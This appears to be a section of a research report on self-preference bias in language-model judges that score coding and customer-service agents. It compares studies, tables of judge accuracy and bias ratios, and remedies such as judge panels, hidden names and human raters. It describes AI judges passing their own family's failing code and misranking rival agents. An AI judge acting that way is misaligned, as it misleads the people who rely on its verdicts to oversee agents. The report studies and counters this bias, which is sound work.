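A little favouritism could produce this lead. Raising one review by half a step, for example from 0.5 to 1, adds about 1.6 points to an agent's average on that dimension. Being half a step too generous in 11 of its 160 reviews of GPT-5.5 would be enough for GPT-5.4 to produce the whole lead. Chance could also explain much of it. If both agents vary from run to run as much as GLM-5.1 did, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

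The two-judge test can't show how generous GPT-5.4 was as a judge, because it used other judges and a different format. The Sonnet judge preferred GPT-5.5 overall, which is some evidence that GPT-5.5's lead is real. Still, it would be safer to treat the two agents as tied until a judge from another family has scored the same sessions.

Opus 4.7's 8.5-point lead over GPT-5.5 is more secure, because a judge that favoured GPT models would have made it smaller.

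### Code with known test results

The most direct evidence on code comes from *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). They had twelve models write solutions to 177 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and turned each of the problems' hidden unit tests into a yes-or-no criterion. Every model then judged whether every solution met each criterion. Running the tests gave the right answers, so the study didn't need a judge or human rater as the reference.

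Their measure starts with an overestimation rate. Of the tests that a model's code fails, it is the share that the judge marks as passed. The ratio then compares the judge's rate for its own code with its rate for models outside its family:

ratio = overestimation rate for own code / average overestimation rate for unrelated models

A judge that is equally lenient towards everyone gets a ratio of 1.

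| Judge | Accuracy | Own failures marked as passed | Unrelated models' failures marked as passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

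GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and also had by far the highest ratio. Both are possible because its code failed only 337 tests. The GPT-5 judge wrongly passed 128 of these, but that is only about 0.2% of its nearly 70,000 verdicts. Measuring accuracy only on GPT-5's own code would also hide the problem, since a judge that passed every test would be right about 94% of the time.

The ratio also depends on how often the judge passes other models' failing code. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both passed 38% of their own failing code, but Haiku also passed much of the other models' failing code, so its ratio is only 1.7. The difference between the two rates is easier to interpret. It is 36 percentage points for GPT-5, 20 for Llama 4 Maverick, and between 13 and 17 for GPT-oss-120B and the two Claude models. A judge with a low ratio can still be inaccurate. Qwen3 235B seldom passed failing code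 from any model, but it was right only 65% of the time because it rejected so much correct code.

Difficulty explains part of GPT-5's self-preference, but apparently not all of it. A strong programmer fails mainly on hard problems, so GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping solutions by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 on the two hardest groups with enough data and 7 on an easier one. They also calculated the ratio using only tests that both GPT-5 and one rival had failed. It was then 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B.

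The numbers are also less precise than they look. The published 95% interval for GPT-5's ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, treats each test as a separate observation. But each problem has about 32 tests, and a judge that mistakes an incorrect solution for a correct one will probably pass it on most of them. Four completely misjudged problems would produce about 128 mistakes, which is GPT-5's total. Resampling whole problems would give a much wider interval.

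A high ratio doesn't show that GPT-5 favors code because it wrote it, since GPT-5 may misread a problem the same way when it writes the solution and when it judges it. The result is equally bad for anyone who relies on the verdict. Disguising the code wouldn't correct a repeated misreading, but using a judge that reads the problem differently might.

### Human-written code

An earlier study found little self-preference in code judging but a strong bias against people. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models write Java and Python functions. The models then judged whether each other's functions, and some written by people, were correct. A test suite supplied the right answers. For each pair of judge and author, the researchers calculated

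bias = share of functions the judge called correct − share that passed the tests

On Java, GPT-4-turbo's bias was +0.41 for its own code and between +0.19 and +0.35 for other models' code, with the highest of those figures for the related GPT-3.5-turbo. The difference in bias between its own code and the rest was statistically significant but negligible in size, and the other judges showed no significant self-preference. These are old models, and even GPT-4-turbo was a poor judge of code, accepting half of the incorrect Java functions.

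When judging human-written code, GPT-4-turbo had a bias of −0.47, and every other judge's bias was also negative. The comparison is partly unfair because Crupi and colleagues kept only problems where the human solution passed the tests, so a judge could underrate human code but never overrate it. Even so, GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the correct human functions, compared with 28% of all correct functions. The researchers suggest this is because human code looks less natural to a model.

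Newer judges may not share this bias. If they do, they could mislead a team deciding whether an agent's patch is better than a developer's.

### A judge from an unrelated family

The usual advice is to pick a judge unrelated to any of the candidates. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) provides data that can test this advice, though on customer service rather than code. It compares 25 agent setups from six companies on simulated retail and airline tasks. Because the tasks involve changes to a database, the benchmark can check, mostly without a model, whether the agent did what the customer needed.

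Two of the judges were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus gave higher scores than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points on a seven-point scale larger for Claude agents than for the others. Bodhwani and colleagues call this the Claude judge's self-preference. But like Explyt's result, it is a difference between two judges, so it could also come from GPT-5.5 underrating Claude agents.

Here, task success offers an outside reference. The table ranks six of the 25 setups by success and by each judge's scores.

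| Agent | Tasks completed | Rank by success | Rank by Opus 4.8 | Rank by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, temperature 0.7 | 87% | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 57% | 13 | 13 | 6 |

Both judges, GPT-5.5 and Opus, overrated the GPT agents. GPT-5.5 also ranked a Qwen agent that completed 57% of its tasks above Claude agents that completed more than 80%. At least in these rankings, GPT-5.5's underrating of Claude agents looks like a bigger error than any bias Opus had towards them. Task completion is an imperfect reference because the judges also scored quality of service, but they were instructed to put task resolution and company policy first.

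GPT-5.5 is unrelated to both Qwen and Claude, yet it misjudged that comparison badly. Over all 25 agents, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with task success, against 0.94 for Opus, even though six of the agents were, like Opus, Claude models. A judge from an unrelated family avoids one source of bias but may have others, and it can be less accurate than a related judge.

An unrelated judge would also be hard to find for AgentLens, because its leaderboard includes models from most of the leading developers. Mistral has no model there, but Chae and colleagues excluded Mistral Large 3 and one other judge from their study of story elements for giving nearly everything similar scores. A judge like that might show no family preference only because it barely distinguishes good work from bad.

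### Panels of judges

A team can reduce the influence of any one model's preferences by using several judges. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from five families. On GPT-5's code, the panel's ratio was 4.2, compared with 20.2 when GPT-5 judged alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas, none of the five changes was statistically significant.

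The remaining 4.2 may not be self-preference. Only one of the five judges was a GPT model, so the others must have made many of the same mistakes. The panel was also unusually good at spotting failures in Gemma and Llama code, with ratios of 0.4 and 0.5. GPT-5's failures are probably harder for any judge to recognise. If so, GPT-5's self-preference is closer to a factor of five than a factor of 20, which roughly matches the comparison with Claude Sonnet on shared failures.

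A panel of judges can't remove errors its members share. Bodhwani and colleagues looked at 87 pairs of agents whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. The best single judge ranked the less successful agent higher in 27 of them, and so did the average of four judges. The panel contained two Claude models and two GPT models, so a more varied one might do better. Leaving a pair unranked when the judge's scores were too close for a reliable ranking halved the error rate to 14.8% on the remaining pairs, but it left more than half of the 87 unranked.

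The choice of panel members can also create a new bias. Suppose AgentLens used one GPT, one Claude and one Gemini judge, and each gave agents from its own family 6 extra points. Agents from all three families would gain 2 points in the panel's average. Comparisons among them would still be fair, but a DeepSeek agent would be at a 2-point disadvantage.

One solution is for each judge to skip agents from its own family, but then different panels score different agents. If the GPT judge is 10 points more lenient than the other two, Claude agents gain 5 points because the GPT and Gemini judges score them, while GPT agents gain nothing. Explyt could correct this by measuring each judge's leniency on agents that all three had scored, such as DeepSeek and GLM-5.1. Pairwise comparisons don't need this correction, because a lenient judge is lenient to both sides.

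### Hiding who did the work

Hiding names takes almost no effort and prevents a scoring error. As the previous section described, judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true. The labels named no model, so a company's reputation can't explain the effect.

Names are a small part of the problem. Ansari and colleagues found that eight models judging medical answers favoured their own by more than a full rank without seeing any names. They also had the models hold 200 simulated patient consultations, then rank the transcripts blind. At every length from two to eight turns, judges placed their own conversations between 0.53 and 0.62 ranks higher than the other judges did. These consultations are much shorter than an AgentLens session, but the preference did not appear to weaken with length.

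The AgentLens pairwise prompt already calls the candidates Agent 1 and Agent 2. A transcript can still reveal which agents they are, for example through the names of a harness's tools or a signature in a commit message. Explyt could replace these identifiers with neutral terms for the judge, as it should for human raters.

### Rewording the text

If judges prefer familiar wording, rewriting every agent's messages in one neutral style should weaken self-preference, though the evidence for this is indirect. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, how predictable a text was to the judge statistically accounted for 61% of the family effect. Pombal and colleagues found less support on code, where nine open-weight judges still had an average ratio of 1.48 on the outputs they found most predictable.

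The same nine judges also guessed which solutions they had written. Their ratio was 1.88 on code they recognised as their own and 0.72 on code they didn't. This suggests that disguising code might reduce self-preference. But a judge may also identify a solution as its own because it looks correct, and then pass it for the same reason.

Rewriting code can itself change the judge's verdict. Crupi and colleagues took functions that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted and altered them without changing what they did, for instance by renaming a variable or changing the type of loop. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Some of these reversals might have happened even if the researchers had resubmitted the original code. A newer judge would still need the same test before anyone relied on its verdicts on rewritten code.

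For AgentLens, rewording the agent's messages would be more useful as an experiment than as a remedy. Pleasantness showed the strongest sign of family preference, and it is supposed to measure how the agent communicates, so rewording would remove part of what the judge has to assess. In the other dimensions, the judge needs exact error messages and commands to check a claim. If GPT-5.5's lead over Sonnet shrank when GPT-5.4 reviewed reworded sessions, wording would be a likely cause of the lead.

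### Narrower criteria

Narrow questions leave less room for taste, but Pombal and colleagues show that they don't eliminate self-preference by themselves. Most judges still favoured their own code when the criterion was a unit test, which is about as narrow and objective as a criterion can be.

The format of the judgement affects self-preference. On IFEval, nine open-weight judges assessed the same responses in several ways. Self-preference was much stronger when a judge compared two responses directly than when it checked criteria or scored each response. Checking criteria was not clearly better than scoring. The researchers suggest that a direct comparison makes it easier for a judge to recognise and favour its own response. This evidence comes from older models and short texts, but it is a reason for Explyt to be careful with pairwise comparisons between models from different families.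 Explyt's nightly tests can run both versions of the assistant on the same model, so family preference should matter much less there.

Explyt's counts are consistent with the idea that structured scoring reduces self-preference. The two judges disagreed once on Pitfalls, where the judge must list faults and calculate a score, and 11 times on Pleasantness. But the Pitfalls formula turns small differences into ties, which makes disagreement less likely whether or not the judges are biased.

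The evidence is mixed on whether questions about communication are especially vulnerable to self-preference. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, Pombal and colleagues found that judges overrated their own answers more in conversations whose theme was communication. However, the estimate was very imprecise, and criteria about the quality of communication showed no such effect.

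More reasoning doesn't seem to reduce self-preference. On IFEval, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort left its self-preference about the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at the default setting to 92% at the three specified levels of effort, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from about 1.0 to about 1.6.

It may be better to choose criteria that the judge can settle from the record. In the LiveCodeBench study, the judge had to work out what code would do, but in the invented billing session, the log already shows the failed static check. To answer a question such as "Did any check fail after the last edit?", the judge has to find a line of output and has little need to assess the code itself. A program could often answer such a question instead, which would remove the judge's preference entirely.

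### Asking people to decide

When two judges disagree about whether code works, a test suite can often show which is right, as in Pombal and colleagues' study, but people have to settle disagreements about dimensions such as Pleasantness.

Explyt could start with the 36 comparisons on which GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 disagreed. Three raters would read each pair of sessions without knowing which agents or judges were involved, and the majority would decide. If the majority agreed with the GPT judge in most of the 29 cases where each judge favoured its own family, the Sonnet judge would be the main source of the bias. An even split would suggest that both judges contribute to it. The raters should also see some of the 121 comparisons on which the judges agreed, since both judges may prefer sessions that people wouldn't.

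The raters would need different instructions for different dimensions. In the study by Bodhwani and colleagues, three people agreed well (alpha 0.79) on how satisfying a customer-service conversation was. But the agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations they found satisfying, almost the same as in the whole sample (57.3%). Raters would therefore have to inspect the repository as well as the chat to settle a dispute about EndResult.

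For Pleasantness, a rater's impression of the chat is the right standard, so Explyt could begin with those 11 disagreements. They involve 22 sessions, which would take each rater about 44 hours to read at the two hours per trajectory that Pisupati and colleagues cite. If the raters sided with the same judge in at least ten of the 11 disagreements, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If the result were closer, Explyt would need more sessions.
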